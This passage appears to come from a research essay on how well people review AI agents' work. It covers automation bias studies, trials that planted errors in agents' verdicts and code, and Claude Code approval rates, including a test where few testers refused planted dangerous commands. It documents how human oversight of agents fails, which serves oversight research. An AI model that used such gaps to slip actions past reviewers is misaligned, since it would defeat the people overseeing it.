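|---|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 | +11.2 |
| 12 events where the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 | −6.2 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 | +5.0 |

Skitka and colleagues wrote in their 1999 abstract that students without the aid outperformed those with it. In the NASA figures, they did so only on events where the aid failed. Aviation Today wrote in *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) that the gap "should set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. The full figures support a milder conclusion, because the aid prevented about 1.8 errors for each one it caused. It did more harm than good only if the errors it caused were at least 1.8 times as harmful as those it prevented. That could easily be true in a SOC, where a wrongly closed alert may be the only sign of an intruder.

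### Competing tasks draw attention away

The 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attributes both complacency and automation bias largely to attention. In the simulator, the target drifts off centre as soon as the participant neglects the joystick, but neglecting an automated gauge usually has no consequence, so people who are short of time look at it less. An on-call engineer who is handling a second incident, or updating a manager every ten minutes, might check the agent less for the same reason, without being lazy or trusting it very much.

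This account fits the finding that people caught the faults when they had nothing else to do. It also explains why expertise offers limited protection, since an experienced engineer has just as many competing demands as a new one. The review found complacency and automation bias in both novices and experts, and simple practice did not cure complacency. Skitka also mentions a companion simulator study in which automation bias remained a problem among pilots flying in pairs.

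Giving reviewers a quiet room and no other work may not be enough to make them check carefully. In the first experiment, the software left at least two faults for people to catch every ten minutes, whereas someone who reviews closed alerts may go for days without finding an error.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in pictures cluttered with other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything tend to give up each search sooner.

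Real alerts can be much rarer than that. In the earlier example, about one in five of the alerts that the AI triage system passes to people is real, but only about one in 3,900 of those it closes. If reviewers missed 30% of the wrong closures in their samples, twelve days of sampling without finding one would rule out only rates above about 14 wrong closures a day, instead of rates above 10.

Improving the agent therefore makes its reviewers miss a larger share of its errors, although fewer errors get through overall. Suppose an agent's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, and its reviewers miss errors at the rates that Wolfe and colleagues found, 16% before the improvement and 30% after it. The share of the agent's decisions that are wrong and get past the reviewer then falls from 1.6% to 0.3%. The better agent is still preferable, even though the worse one keeps reviewers more alert, but a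 company would be wrong to assume that its reviewers still catch 84% of errors.

The exact percentages may not apply to IT alerts, because people judged each picture by sight within seconds, whereas an analyst reads log entries and may look up who owns an account. This gives the analyst more time to notice a problem, but also more steps to skip when tired.

### Whether infrequent checking is a mistake

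In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Moray and Inagaki argue that a missed fault doesn't prove that anyone was complacent. A person watching several things has to divide their time among them. The best rate for checking each one depends on how often it fails and how serious a failure would be, and someone who checks at exactly those rates will still miss some faults. Checking is complacent only if it is less frequent than the best rate. Moray and Inagaki object that calling behaviour complacent means "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article about safety investigations).

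In the gauge experiment, each fault lasted ten seconds, so someone who looked at the gauges every 30 seconds would catch only a third of the faults the software missed. Checking that often may be sensible for someone told to concentrate on two other tasks. The researchers counted the faults people caught, and a low count can't show how often they looked or should have looked.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to supply the missing standard by assigning penalties to the way people divide their attention in a flight simulation and calculating the best strategy. When the model is applied to data from earlier experiments, people with constant, highly reliable automation appear to have monitored it less efficiently than they could have. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less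 so. The result supports the critics on the cause of the poor monitoring, though it also implies that people were not checking in the best way.

The 1992 report contains some evidence against the critics. The group with changing reliability caught far more faults and did not do significantly worse with the joystick or the fuel. Since extra checking did not measurably hurt their other work, the other group could probably have checked more too. The people whose software always missed seven faults per block had more reason to check than the group with changing reliability, whose software missed four or five on average, yet they caught fewer of the missed faults. With only 24 participants, the study could have missed a difference in effort or in the smaller tasks, so the results don't prove that anyone checked too little, but they make it hard to argue that everyone was checking at the best rate.

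Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, object for a different reason. They regard complacency as a folk model, an everyday label that sounds like an explanation but isn't one. Such a label replaces one vague word with another, fits almost any accident and can't be proved wrong. The 1992 report quotes an example from NASA's coding manual for aviation incidents, which defines complacency as "self-satisfaction which may result in non-vigilance", although investigators can't observe self-satisfaction any more than they can complacency.

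*The danger of losing situation awareness* makes a similar criticism of the 2010 review, which links complacency to biased attention and to people losing track of what is happening. The paper cites John Flach's earlier warning that such explanations are circular. A company could make the same mistake after an engineer approves a harmful rollback, if the incident report blames complacency and its only evidence of complacency is the approval itself. The company would not learn whether the information about the rollback was hard to open or the engineer was handling another incident.

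This criticism applies better to incident reports than to the experiments. A company can count how often engineers open the queries behind a diagnosis and compare that with how often the agent is wrong. Complacency then describes a measurable shortfall in checking, which has to be explained by something else, such as workload. The attention account also makes a testable prediction, that people will check well once they have no competing task, and the second gauge experiment supported it.

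Research on SOCs has barely addressed this dispute. Tilbury and Flowerday (2024), in *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers*, propose four conditions for limiting automation bias, which concern the choice of tasks and processes, appraisal of the automation's performance, and analyst training. They want experienced analysts to remain central to the work. These conditions don't settle whether an analyst who accepts a tool's verdict is being irrational, but performance appraisal would help, because relying on a tool that is wrong once in 10,000 alerts may be sensible, while relying equally on one that is wrong once in 50 probably isn't.

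### When a review is worth its cost

A company can turn Moray and Inagaki's condition into a rough test. Reviewing a decision pays when

(chance of error) × (chance the reviewer catches it) × (loss if nobody does) > cost of the review.

Suppose a review takes five minutes and costs $5, a reviewer catches half of the errors, and an uncaught error costs $20,000. If the agent is wrong 0.1% of the time, a review saves $10 on average (0.001 × 0.5 × $20,000), so it is worth doing. If the agent is wrong 0.01% of the time, a review saves only $1 on average, so an engineer can reasonably skip it. The break-even error rate is 0.05%, or one decision in 2,000.

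The result also depends on how well people review. If the reviewer catches only 20% of errors, a review saves $4 even at the higher error rate, which is less than it costs. A company could then correctly conclude that its reviews waste money without realizing that this is because its reviewers are too busy to do them properly.

Here is the test applied, with the same costs, to the alerts the AI triage system closes each day. The high-risk group is the same as in the earlier risk-weighted sample.

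| Closed alerts | Wrong closures | Average saving per review | Does a $5 review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19,507 | 5 | $2.56 | No |
| 2,000 high-risk alerts | 4 | $20.00 | Yes |
| 17,507 others | 1 | $0.57 | No |

Reviewing every closed alert would cost more than it saved, but reviewing all the high-risk ones would be worth the cost. Reviewing the high-risk alerts would take about 21 eight-hour shifts a day, so a company without that many analysts would have to review only the riskiest of them.

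The test assumes that each error is a separate loss. Suppose an agent closes 10,000 alerts a day and is wrong 0.01% of the time. It might make one mistake every day, or it might make none for 99 days and then a hundred in one day after a faulty update. The average is the same, but the hundred wrongly closed alerts might include every alert that one intruder set off. The company could then lose its whole customer database, which might cost far more than a hundred unrelated errors.

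A review can also be worth much more when errors cluster. If someone reads a random 100 closures on the bad day and recognises half of the wrong ones, they have about a 39% chance of catching at least one. The team can then stop the agent and reopen the other closures, but under the formula this would count as preventing only one $20,000 loss.

The test also requires an error rate, which a company often doesn't know. If a sample of 500 contains no errors, the rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, so a review could save anywhere from nothing to $60 on average. Showing that the rate is below the break-even point would take twelve such samples and cost $30,000.

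A team that stops reviewing because the error rate is low also stops measuring that rate, so it may not notice a rise. In security, an intruder may deliberately raise the rate by learning which alerts nobody reads and trying to set off only those. Some review is therefore worth doing even when the test shows that the average review isn't, because the company can use it to check whether that result still holds.

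Even with accurate figures, an engineer may weigh a review differently than the company does. A review at 3 a.m. interrupts the engineer's sleep, while the company bears most of the loss if the agent is wrong. The engineer may therefore rationally skip reviews that would be worthwhile for the company.

### How far the experiments apply to on-call work

Errors are much rarer in a good on-call system than in the simulators, and checking takes more work. The students could check a gauge at a glance, but an engineer who doubts a diagnosis may have to run several queries and work out what else could explain the results. Both differences suggest that engineers would check less than the students did.

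Other differences suggest that engineers would catch more errors than the students did. The faults in the gauge experiment disappeared after ten seconds, while a diagnosis stays on the ticket, where a colleague can question it the next morning. The students took part for course credit and had nothing to lose if the simulated aircraft missed a signal, whereas engineers have to deal with the outage if they approve a bad repair. Many engineers also know the system well.

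Wrong advice was also easier to recognise in Skitka's experiment, because the students knew their gauges were always right. An engineer may have to choose between an agent's explanation and a misleading chart. Following the agent could then be reasonable even if it turns out to be wrong, and a study that counted this as automation bias would overstate the problem. Trials with AI agents are closer to this situation than Skitka's experiment was.

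Based on the experiments, busy people, even experienced ones, will probably catch fewer errors than their employers expect. The experiments don't show how many errors an on-call engineer would miss, or whether more checking would be worth the time.

Finding out whether engineers check reliable automation too little would take an experiment on real on-call teams. Researchers could insert faults into an agent's diagnoses, often for some teams and rarely for others, and remove each one before it could do harm. They would record which evidence engineers opened, how long they took and what else they were handling, then use the cost of reviews and incidents to estimate how much checking was worthwhile. Engineers who checked less than that would be complacent, even if they missed no faults.

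Such a study would have to be large, because it would need about 90 seeded faults in each group to reliably distinguish a 70% catch rate from a 50% one. If one diagnosis in 200 contained a seeded fault, each group would have to review 18,000 diagnoses. At five minutes each, that is 1,500 hours per group, so several companies would probably have to pool their results.

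## How often reviewers catch errors made by AI agents

The aids in the flight simulations showed a light or gave a one-line instruction. An AI agent also gives reasons, which may help a reviewer spot a mistake or may make the mistake more convincing. Researchers have recently begun to plant errors in agents' work and count how many people catch them. In one such trial, professional security analysts had to pick out phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files.

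### Wrong verdicts on suspicious emails

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, recruited 167 analysts from outside Microsoft and asked each to classify 25 emails as malicious or harmless. Microsoft employees had reported the emails as suspicious, and experts had determined which were malicious. Bono works for Microsoft, which was testing its own product.

He divided the analysts at random into three groups. The first, with 52 people, worked without the agent and saw the emails in random order. The second, with 56, saw the agent's verdict on each email and a short explanation, and the emails the agent had called malicious came first. The other 59 saw the emails in the same order as the second group but didn't know that an agent had sorted them.

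The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted two in each queue. In one, he changed the verdict on a malicious email to "not malicious" and attached an explanation that suited a harmless email of the same kind. For example, an email posing as a message from Microsoft 365 came with the explanation for a genuine one. In the other, he labelled a harmless email as malicious. He told the analysts who saw the verdicts that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and about 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which matched the queues they received.

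| Email | Analysts' answer | Saw the agent's verdict | Worked without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, but the agent called it harmless | Harmless (a missed attack) | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, but the agent called it malicious | Malicious (a false alarm) | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, and the agent agreed | Harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious, and the agent agreed | Malicious | 88% | 82% |

Analysts who saw a false "not malicious" verdict were much more likely to miss the attack. Each analyst saw only one such email, so the true difference in miss rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 46 percentage points.

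False "malicious" verdicts made no statistically significant difference, but the trial was too small to rule out a gap of 20 points. Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts. Analysts with the agent spent 53% longer on malicious emails than the group without it, which supports his conclusion. However, they missed more than half of the false alarms, apparently because these emails were hard to judge with or without an agent.

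The order of the emails may explain part of the first result. Analysts who saw the verdicts always reached the wrongly cleared email after the five that the agent had flagged, when they may have been tired or expecting only harmless emails. In the group without the agent, that email could appear anywhere in the sequence. The third group's miss rate could help separate the effect of the order from that of the verdict, but Bono doesn't report it.

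Analysts who accepted a false "not malicious" verdict were not necessarily careless. Of the emails the agent correctly cleared, analysts working without it wrongly called 35% malicious, while those who saw its verdicts wrongly called 14% malicious. The verdict made people readier to answer "harmless" whether or not the agent was right. Psychologists use a measure called d′ for how well people tell two things apart regardless of which answer they favour, with 0 meaning they are guessing. A rough calculation from the group averages gives a d′ of about 1.3 without the agent and 1.2 with it, so the verdict affected which answer analysts favoured far more than how well they could judge an email.

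The scoring gave analysts a reason to favour "harmless" for emails that the agent had cleared. They earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, so answering "malicious" was worthwhile only if they thought the chance that the email was malicious was above 20%. They knew before opening a cleared email that this chance was about 5%, so they needed fairly strong evidence to disagree with the agent. By Moray and Inagaki's standard, some of the missed attacks resulted from a sensible strategy.

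### Whether anyone should read what the agent clears

Microsoft's product already closes the emails it classifies as harmless without showing them to an analyst. Bono defends this because analysts mostly agree with the agent's classification of these emails, so reviewing them takes time and achieves little. By his estimate, analysts who read only the flagged emails found 6.5 times as many malicious ones per minute as analysts without the agent. About 83% of that gain came from having fewer harmless emails to read.

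The trial's own results are less favourable to the rule than Bono suggests. If nobody reviews the cleared emails, every wrongly cleared one gets through, whereas the analysts who did review them caught 54%. They took about 37 minutes to read the 20 cleared emails in a queue, which comes to a little over an hour for each attack they caught. (The paper gives its reading times in seconds, but nobody could open a folder of evidence and judge it in 1.8 seconds, so they must be minutes.)

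Reading only the emails that the agent flags also lowers the share of attacks that the team catches. In these queues, the agent flagged 80% of the malicious emails and analysts confirmed 88% of those, so the team would catch 70% of attacks. If analysts also read the unflagged emails, they would catch 54% of the remaining 20%, for a total of about 81%. Analysts without the agent caught 79%. A security team that deals with serious attackers might consider it worth an hour of work to catch one more attack.

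The rule makes more sense when errors are rare. In the earlier example of 20,000 alerts a day, the AI triage system closes 19,507, including five real ones that it should have left open. Reviewing all the closed alerts takes about 1,626 hours. If reviewers catch 54% of the errors, they find 2.7 of the five, or one for about every 600 hours of review. At $5 per five-minute review, finding each error costs about $36,000, well above the $20,000 loss assumed in the previous section.

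The true yield would probably be even lower, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. One in 20 of the cleared emails in Microsoft's trial was malicious, while one in 3,900 of the closed alerts in the example was wrongly closed. A reviewer who read 96 closed alerts per shift would see a wrong closure about once in 41 shifts. Bono's analysts also had only 25 emails to read and earned more if they were quick and accurate. If reviewers of closed alerts caught 27% of errors, each catch would take about 1,200 hours.

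Faster reading would make the review worth its cost, but only if alerts were as quick to judge as emails and reviewers stayed as attentive as they were in the trial. At 1.8 minutes per alert, the trial's pace, reviewing every closed alert would take about 585 hours, and each error caught would cost about $13,000 if reviewers still found 54% of the errors.

Bono's rule is easiest to defend for most closed alerts and hardest for the 2,000 high-risk ones, where catching each error would cost roughly $4,600. A company could follow the rule for the other alerts and still read a small random sample to track the agent's error rate.

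### Checking without finding the fault

An engineer who reviews a repair has to think of the ways it could fail, whereas an analyst who reviews an email chooses between two answers. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to repair review. The researchers gave 36 people who knew Python six short tasks each, and an AI agent wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks, and in another two it had a fault that made the supplied checks fail. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had warned all participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

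The participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%), although they did more than run the required checks in 65 of those cases. The table shows where each attempt ended.

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible fault that wasn't there | 5 |
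| Produced a result that exposed the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, the agent's program added up a member's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this error. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see it at once, because the balance should be zero. Some participants asked the agent to check its own code, but that left the agent to decide what might be wrong.

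The same thing could happen with the online shop's rollback. An engineer might confirm that the previous release starts, its memory use is level and a test payment succeeds, but not ask whether it can read orders saved by the new release. Even if the approval request links to all of its evidence, the engineer could draw the wrong conclusion from it, as the five people who misread a revealing result did.

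Participants rarely realised they had missed a defect. Of the 43 failures with a valid confidence rating, 34 (79%) were accompanied by a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. An engineer's confidence in a repair is therefore weak evidence that the repair is correct. Time spent was a better indicator. People took an average of 10.8 minutes when they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, though some of the extra time was presumably spent repairing the code.

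Skill in Python seemed to matter more than familiarity with AI. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who didn't. This supports the view that reviewers need to keep their own technical skills, even if they have experience supervising agents.

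Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether an obvious failure makes people more careful. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9.1%). If this is right, an agent's visible mistake might improve review of only the next ticket. The researchers call the result suggestive. The 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. Participants as a whole did no better on silent defects after seeing a visible failure than before.

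By contrast, in a simulated security operations centre experiment reported in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026), participants who received misleading advice early in a session tended to remain sceptical and kept overriding the tool after it had improved. Those who saw it succeed early came to accept its advice with little scrutiny. Not all of the participants were professional analysts, and the paper mainly describes patterns of behaviour. Frequent overriding also doesn't show that reviewers are catching errors, because a suspicious analyst rejects good advice along with bad.

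### What approval rates can show

Most companies don't plant errors to test their reviewers. Counting how often staff accept an agent's work is easier, and Banstola and colleagues did this with the AI assistant they built for a university security operations center. They compared the assistant's draft reports with the reports that analysts filed on 108 tickets between late April and July 2026. Three of the six analysts closed 100 of these tickets. The analysts reused some or all of the draft's text in 91% of tickets, reached the same verdict as the draft in 67% and kept its recommended action in 69%.

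In the first four weeks, the analysts used the assistant on only three tickets. It described the results of its database searches in words, and a language model can write a convincing result for a search that never happened. The researchers then had ordinary software take a screenshot of each web page the assistant consulted and attach it to the draft. The model produced only text, so it could not have invented the screenshots. In the last four weeks of the study, the analysts used the assistant on 48% of their tickets. They kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of the reports where these were available.

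A screenshot confirms that a search returned a particular result, but not that the assistant searched for the right thing or drew the right conclusion. On one ticket, the alert linked to a known piece of malware as background. The assistant looked up that malware and reported it as though it were on the university's machine, although nothing connected the two. A screenshot of that search would have been genuine, but it would not have shown whether the malware was on the machine.

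Banstola and colleagues argue that their analysts did not trust the assistant blindly. Analysts changed verdicts they disagreed with, and one caught an invented web address by asking where it had come from. But nobody independently checked the closed tickets, so the number of errors the analysts missed is unknown.

The high rate of reuse doesn't establish complacency, because careful analysts would also reuse most of the drafts if they were accurate. The disagreements don't establish sound judgement either. In 26 of the 36 cases where the verdicts differed, the assistant was uncertain and the analyst closed the ticket as harmless. Fifteen of these involved the same alert, for a type of network connection that students often set up for their own projects. The analysts knew this, which was information the assistant lacked, so they were probably right in most cases. But an intruder could use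 the same type of connection, and an analyst who closed the alert out of habit would leave the same record.

The analysts' changes also nearly always reduced the work to be done. They deleted the recommended action on 34 tickets and never added one that the assistant had not suggested. This might reflect good local knowledge or a wish to clear the queue. To find out which, independent analysts would have to reinvestigate some of the tickets without seeing the assistant's verdict or the original analyst's.

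Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing software, asks users for permission before it runs certain commands. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approve 93% of these requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%. Anthropic presented both figures in support of a feature that replaces most of these requests with an automatic check.

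An approval rate of 97% is compatible with careful review, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in a thousand were dangerous. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work. Anthropic suggests that users are examining plans more closely than single commands, which seems likely. But people also reject plans because they prefer another approach or have changed their minds, so the 39% isn't a rate of caught errors.

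Users also let agents act without approval more often as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, new users let the agent run with no approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions behind them. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in, though these figures don't measure whether they step in soon enough.

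To measure whether people read permission requests, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Once per session, the software replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run whatever the tester chose. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The fall may be due to fatigue, or it may be because people who click quickly get through more requests.

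Anthropic had a commercial reason to want a low figure, and the testers had little reason to be careful with a practice project that wasn't theirs. On-call engineers would probably do better with their own company's systems. Even if they were three times as likely to refuse, though, they would still approve 59% of such commands. The result is strong evidence against asking people to approve every command. It is weaker evidence against an approval gate that interrupts an engineer three times a week, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

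Refusing a repair also takes more effort than approving it, because an engineer can approve it with one button but has to find the fault without the agent's answer after refusing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra work.

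### Repairs to production systems

The three studies with planted errors produced very different catch rates.

| Study | What people reviewed | How common the errors were | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bono | Emails that the agent had called harmless | 1 in 20 | 54% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Short programs that passed basic checks | 1 in 2 | 39% |
| Anthropic | Single commands during a coding session | 1 per session | 13.6% |

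The rarity of errors can't be the only reason catch rates differ, since the programmers faced the most frequent errors and still caught a smaller share than the email analysts. The difficulty of the task and the reviewer's reasons for caring also matter. An approval request for a production repair might be as hard to assess as the programs and as easy to click through as the commands. Far more is also at stake than with either, so none of these rates can substitute for the missing rate for production repairs.

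No published controlled study appears to have measured how often engineers catch wrong repairs that an AI agent proposes for a production system. Some research comes close. In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, D'Antonio and Xie (2025) followed eight on-call engineers at AWS through 232 incidents over 17 weeks. An assistant posted a first assessment of each incident, typically within 36 seconds. Later in the study, a second agent compared that assessment with what had resolved the incident. This comparison could have shown how often the assistant was wrong and whether the engineers had followed it, but the researchers used it to suggest improvements to the team's written procedures. The study tracked repair times and the state of the documentation, and it had no control group.

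Other studies record what engineers say. In *ARGUS* (2026), six on-call engineers at one company tried an agent that diagnoses faults in clusters of machines, and the paper reports that engineers verify each command before running it. They may do so, but the programmers who missed silent defects were also confident in their checking. In *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), about 41% of 101 infrastructure and operations workers wanted AI to help at the start of an incident, for example by identifying the affected services. The paper reports that respondents did not want AI to repair production systems without human oversight. Their answers show strong support for approval gates but do not show how well they would use them.

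Researchers have also begun to run experiments on how people approve agents' actions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers recruited through social media made 960 decisions to approve or deny an agent's actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) put people in charge of an assistant that handled email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. Neither experiment reproduces the pressure of an outage or an engineer's knowledge of their own system.

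A trial with working engineers could test whether reviewers notice bad AI-written code changes, using the same design as an earlier trial at Meta. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes how Meta randomly gave some of its engineers AI-written changes during ordinary reviews and compared those engineers with others who received none. Meta wanted to know whether reviews took longer and whether engineers accepted the changes.

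A first trial could use staged incidents on a copy of a real system. Suppose 80 engineers each handle eight incidents in half a day. Half the engineers get an agent's diagnosis and proposed repair for each incident, and one of the eight repairs is wrong. It might restart the wrong service, hide the symptom, or roll back to a release that can't read new orders. The other engineers get the same alerts and data but choose the repairs themselves. This comparison is essential because Microsoft's analysts misjudged almost half of one type of email even without an agent misleading them.

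Independent engineers would agree on the correct repair for each incident beforehand. The researchers would count how many wrong repairs each group applied, how many correct repairs the first group refused, and how long the service stayed down. Refusals of correct repairs matter because an engineer who rejected everything would catch every error while the outage continued. The researchers should also record what evidence each engineer opened, to distinguish complacency from automation bias.

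Forty engineers per group would give the trial about an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one Microsoft's trial found for missed attacks. Detecting a difference between rates of 20% and 30% would take about 290 per group. The smaller version would use 320 hours of engineers' time, which several large companies could fit into their normal incident practice.

Staged incidents would still overstate how well people review, since the engineers would know they were in a trial and would meet errors more often than usual. The larger experiment on real on-call teams, outlined in the previous section, would avoid this problem. It could use Anthropic's method, in which the software changes only the text of an approval request and never runs the planted command. If an engineer approved a planted command, the correct request would appear immediately. The researchers would have to exclude severe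 outages, when even a short delay could do harm, so the experiment would provide the least evidence about approvals during those outages, which matter most.

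## Which changes to the review task help people catch errors

Until someone runs such a trial, companies must choose remedies based on experiments with simulated cockpits and life support systems, plus a few small studies of security alerts. Several popular ideas, such as reminding people to check, made no measurable difference in those experiments, but letting people see the automation fail before they depended on it worked better.

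### Failures in training

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested this with 88 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life support system. The students spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults by hand and had to pass a test on another day. They then worked with an automated aid that named the cause of each fault and carried out the repair once they confirmed it. To check a diagnosis, they could open tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could be wrong and told them always to cross-check.

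The aid's first diagnosis was wrong for half of the students and right for the other half. After 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, every student received a wrong one. Of the 44 students who had seen the early failure, 2 (4.5%) followed this wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 (20%) who hadn't. Whether the aid had been right 5 or 20 times made no significant difference. The comparison rests on eleven errors, so the true benefit could be much smaller.

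Five of those eleven students had opened every piece of evidence they needed, and four of the five seem to have looked at it without taking it in. A company that only logged which charts its engineers opened would count reviewers like these four as careful.

The benefit also seems to cover only the kind of failure that people have seen. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 23 students on a similar simulation. During training, one group saw the aid raise no alarm for two of the ten faults, while the other was only told that failures might occur. The first time the aid missed a fault in the main session, 18% of the first group overlooked it, compared with 80% of the second. The second time, the rates were nearly equal (18% and 22%), presumably because everyone had learned from the first miss.

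When the aid gave a false diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it. Seeing missed alarms in training made no difference. Bahner and colleagues describe the reverse result in an earlier experiment, where students who had seen false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't watch the system any more closely when the aid was silent.

A SOC's analysts would therefore need to practise catching both wrong closures and wrong actions. In one drill, the agent might attribute a memory problem to the online shop's new release when a slow database had caused it. In another, it might close a real alert. Two half-day sessions a year for 20 analysts would take 160 hours, about what the SOC in the earlier example spends on flagged alerts in four days, and the training time doesn't rise with the number of alerts. Nobody knows how often people would need a refresher. The effect on the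 students lasted through a two-hour session, but the programmers who missed silent defects seemed more careful only on the task right after a visible failure.

Telling people about the problem helps less. Skitka gave 144 students one of three briefings before they used the flight simulator and its fallible aid. Students told that they could check the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong ones. Those told that they must check followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. A third group, taught how people come to miss events and follow bad advice, followed 2.59, but the lesson did not affect how many unannounced events they missed. For half of the students, the aid added "Verify" to every instruction, which made no difference to either kind of error.

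The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. These results fit that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", because even the best-instructed students followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

### Giving the task back for a while

A company can also switch the automation off for short periods. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, had people fly a simulator for three 30-minute sessions while software watched the engine status and sometimes failed. For the first 40 minutes, everyone caught few of the failures. Midway through the second session, some participants took over the engine task for ten minutes. Others did so only if they had been monitoring poorly, and a control group never did. Once the software resumed the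 task, participants in the first two groups caught significantly more of its failures.

Ten minutes in ninety is a ninth of the time. If the SOC in the earlier example handled a ninth of its 493 flagged alerts without the AI, at twenty minutes each instead of five, it would need almost 14 more hours of analyst time a day, or nearly two shifts. The SOC could instead hand work back only to analysts whose reviews have gotten worse, but it would first have to measure review quality to identify them. It should also hand work back during quiet periods, because an analyst in the middle of an alert storm needs the AI's help.

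### Accountability and a second pair of eyes

Holding people accountable adds almost no work per alert, which makes it attractive when alerts are many. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) found that people who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less prone to automation bias in a simulated cockpit. However, in *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues), imposing accountability on professional pilots didn't significantly change their performance. Only a later analysis singled out pilots who said they felt accountable. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more, so this analysis doesn't show that a company can get people to check more by holding them accountable.

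Recording the approver's name in a log is a form of imposed accountability, and it probably adds little because on-call engineers already answer for outages. Managers' targets could matter more, since an engineer whose manager counts closed tickets has a reason to close them. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* similarly argues that time pressure and productivity targets cause a drift from scrutiny to routine acceptance.

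Adding a second reviewer may not reduce errors. In Skitka's experiment with 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed all the buttons, while the other did multiplication problems and helped watch the instruments. The pairs missed about as many events and followed about as many wrong instructions as the students working alone. Skitka also cites an experiment in which people made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen in groups of three as they did alone, apparently because each person made less effort.

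If one reviewer catches 54% of errors, the rate at which Microsoft's analysts caught wrongly cleared emails, then two people who review the same cases separately and make unrelated mistakes would together catch 79%. This estimate doesn't apply to two people at the same screen, because they are not independent reviewers.

In practice, a second engineer is more likely to miss an error that the first one missed. Say each reviewer catches 90% of the obvious errors, which make up half the total, and only 18% of the subtle ones, which make up the rest. One reviewer still catches 54% on average, but two now catch 66%. Reading all 493 flagged alerts twice would take another 41 hours a day. A team could more easily find time for a second reviewer on the few repairs that nobody can undo, and should hide the first reviewer's decision from the second.

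### Judging before the agent does

Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the agent's answer, so that the answer doesn't influence them. Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBuddy*, warn that such techniques, including delaying the AI's answer, may lead experienced analysts who already distrust the AI to reject good advice. Neither paper tests a required first judgement on engineers or analysts, so the case for it in IT rests on research in other fields.

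Spending an extra five minutes on each of the 493 alerts would double the staff time. Doing this for closed alerts would mean reading all of them, which the triage system was meant to avoid. The extra time could work for a handful of serious repairs a week.

Recording first judgements would also give the company data that a log of final approvals lacks. Suppose a team reviews 200 incidents whose cause is now certain and finds that seeing the agent's answer led engineers to correct 30 wrong first judgements and abandon 5 right ones. The agent helped on balance, and the team can study the five cases in which it misled someone who had been right.

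### Explanations and confidence figures

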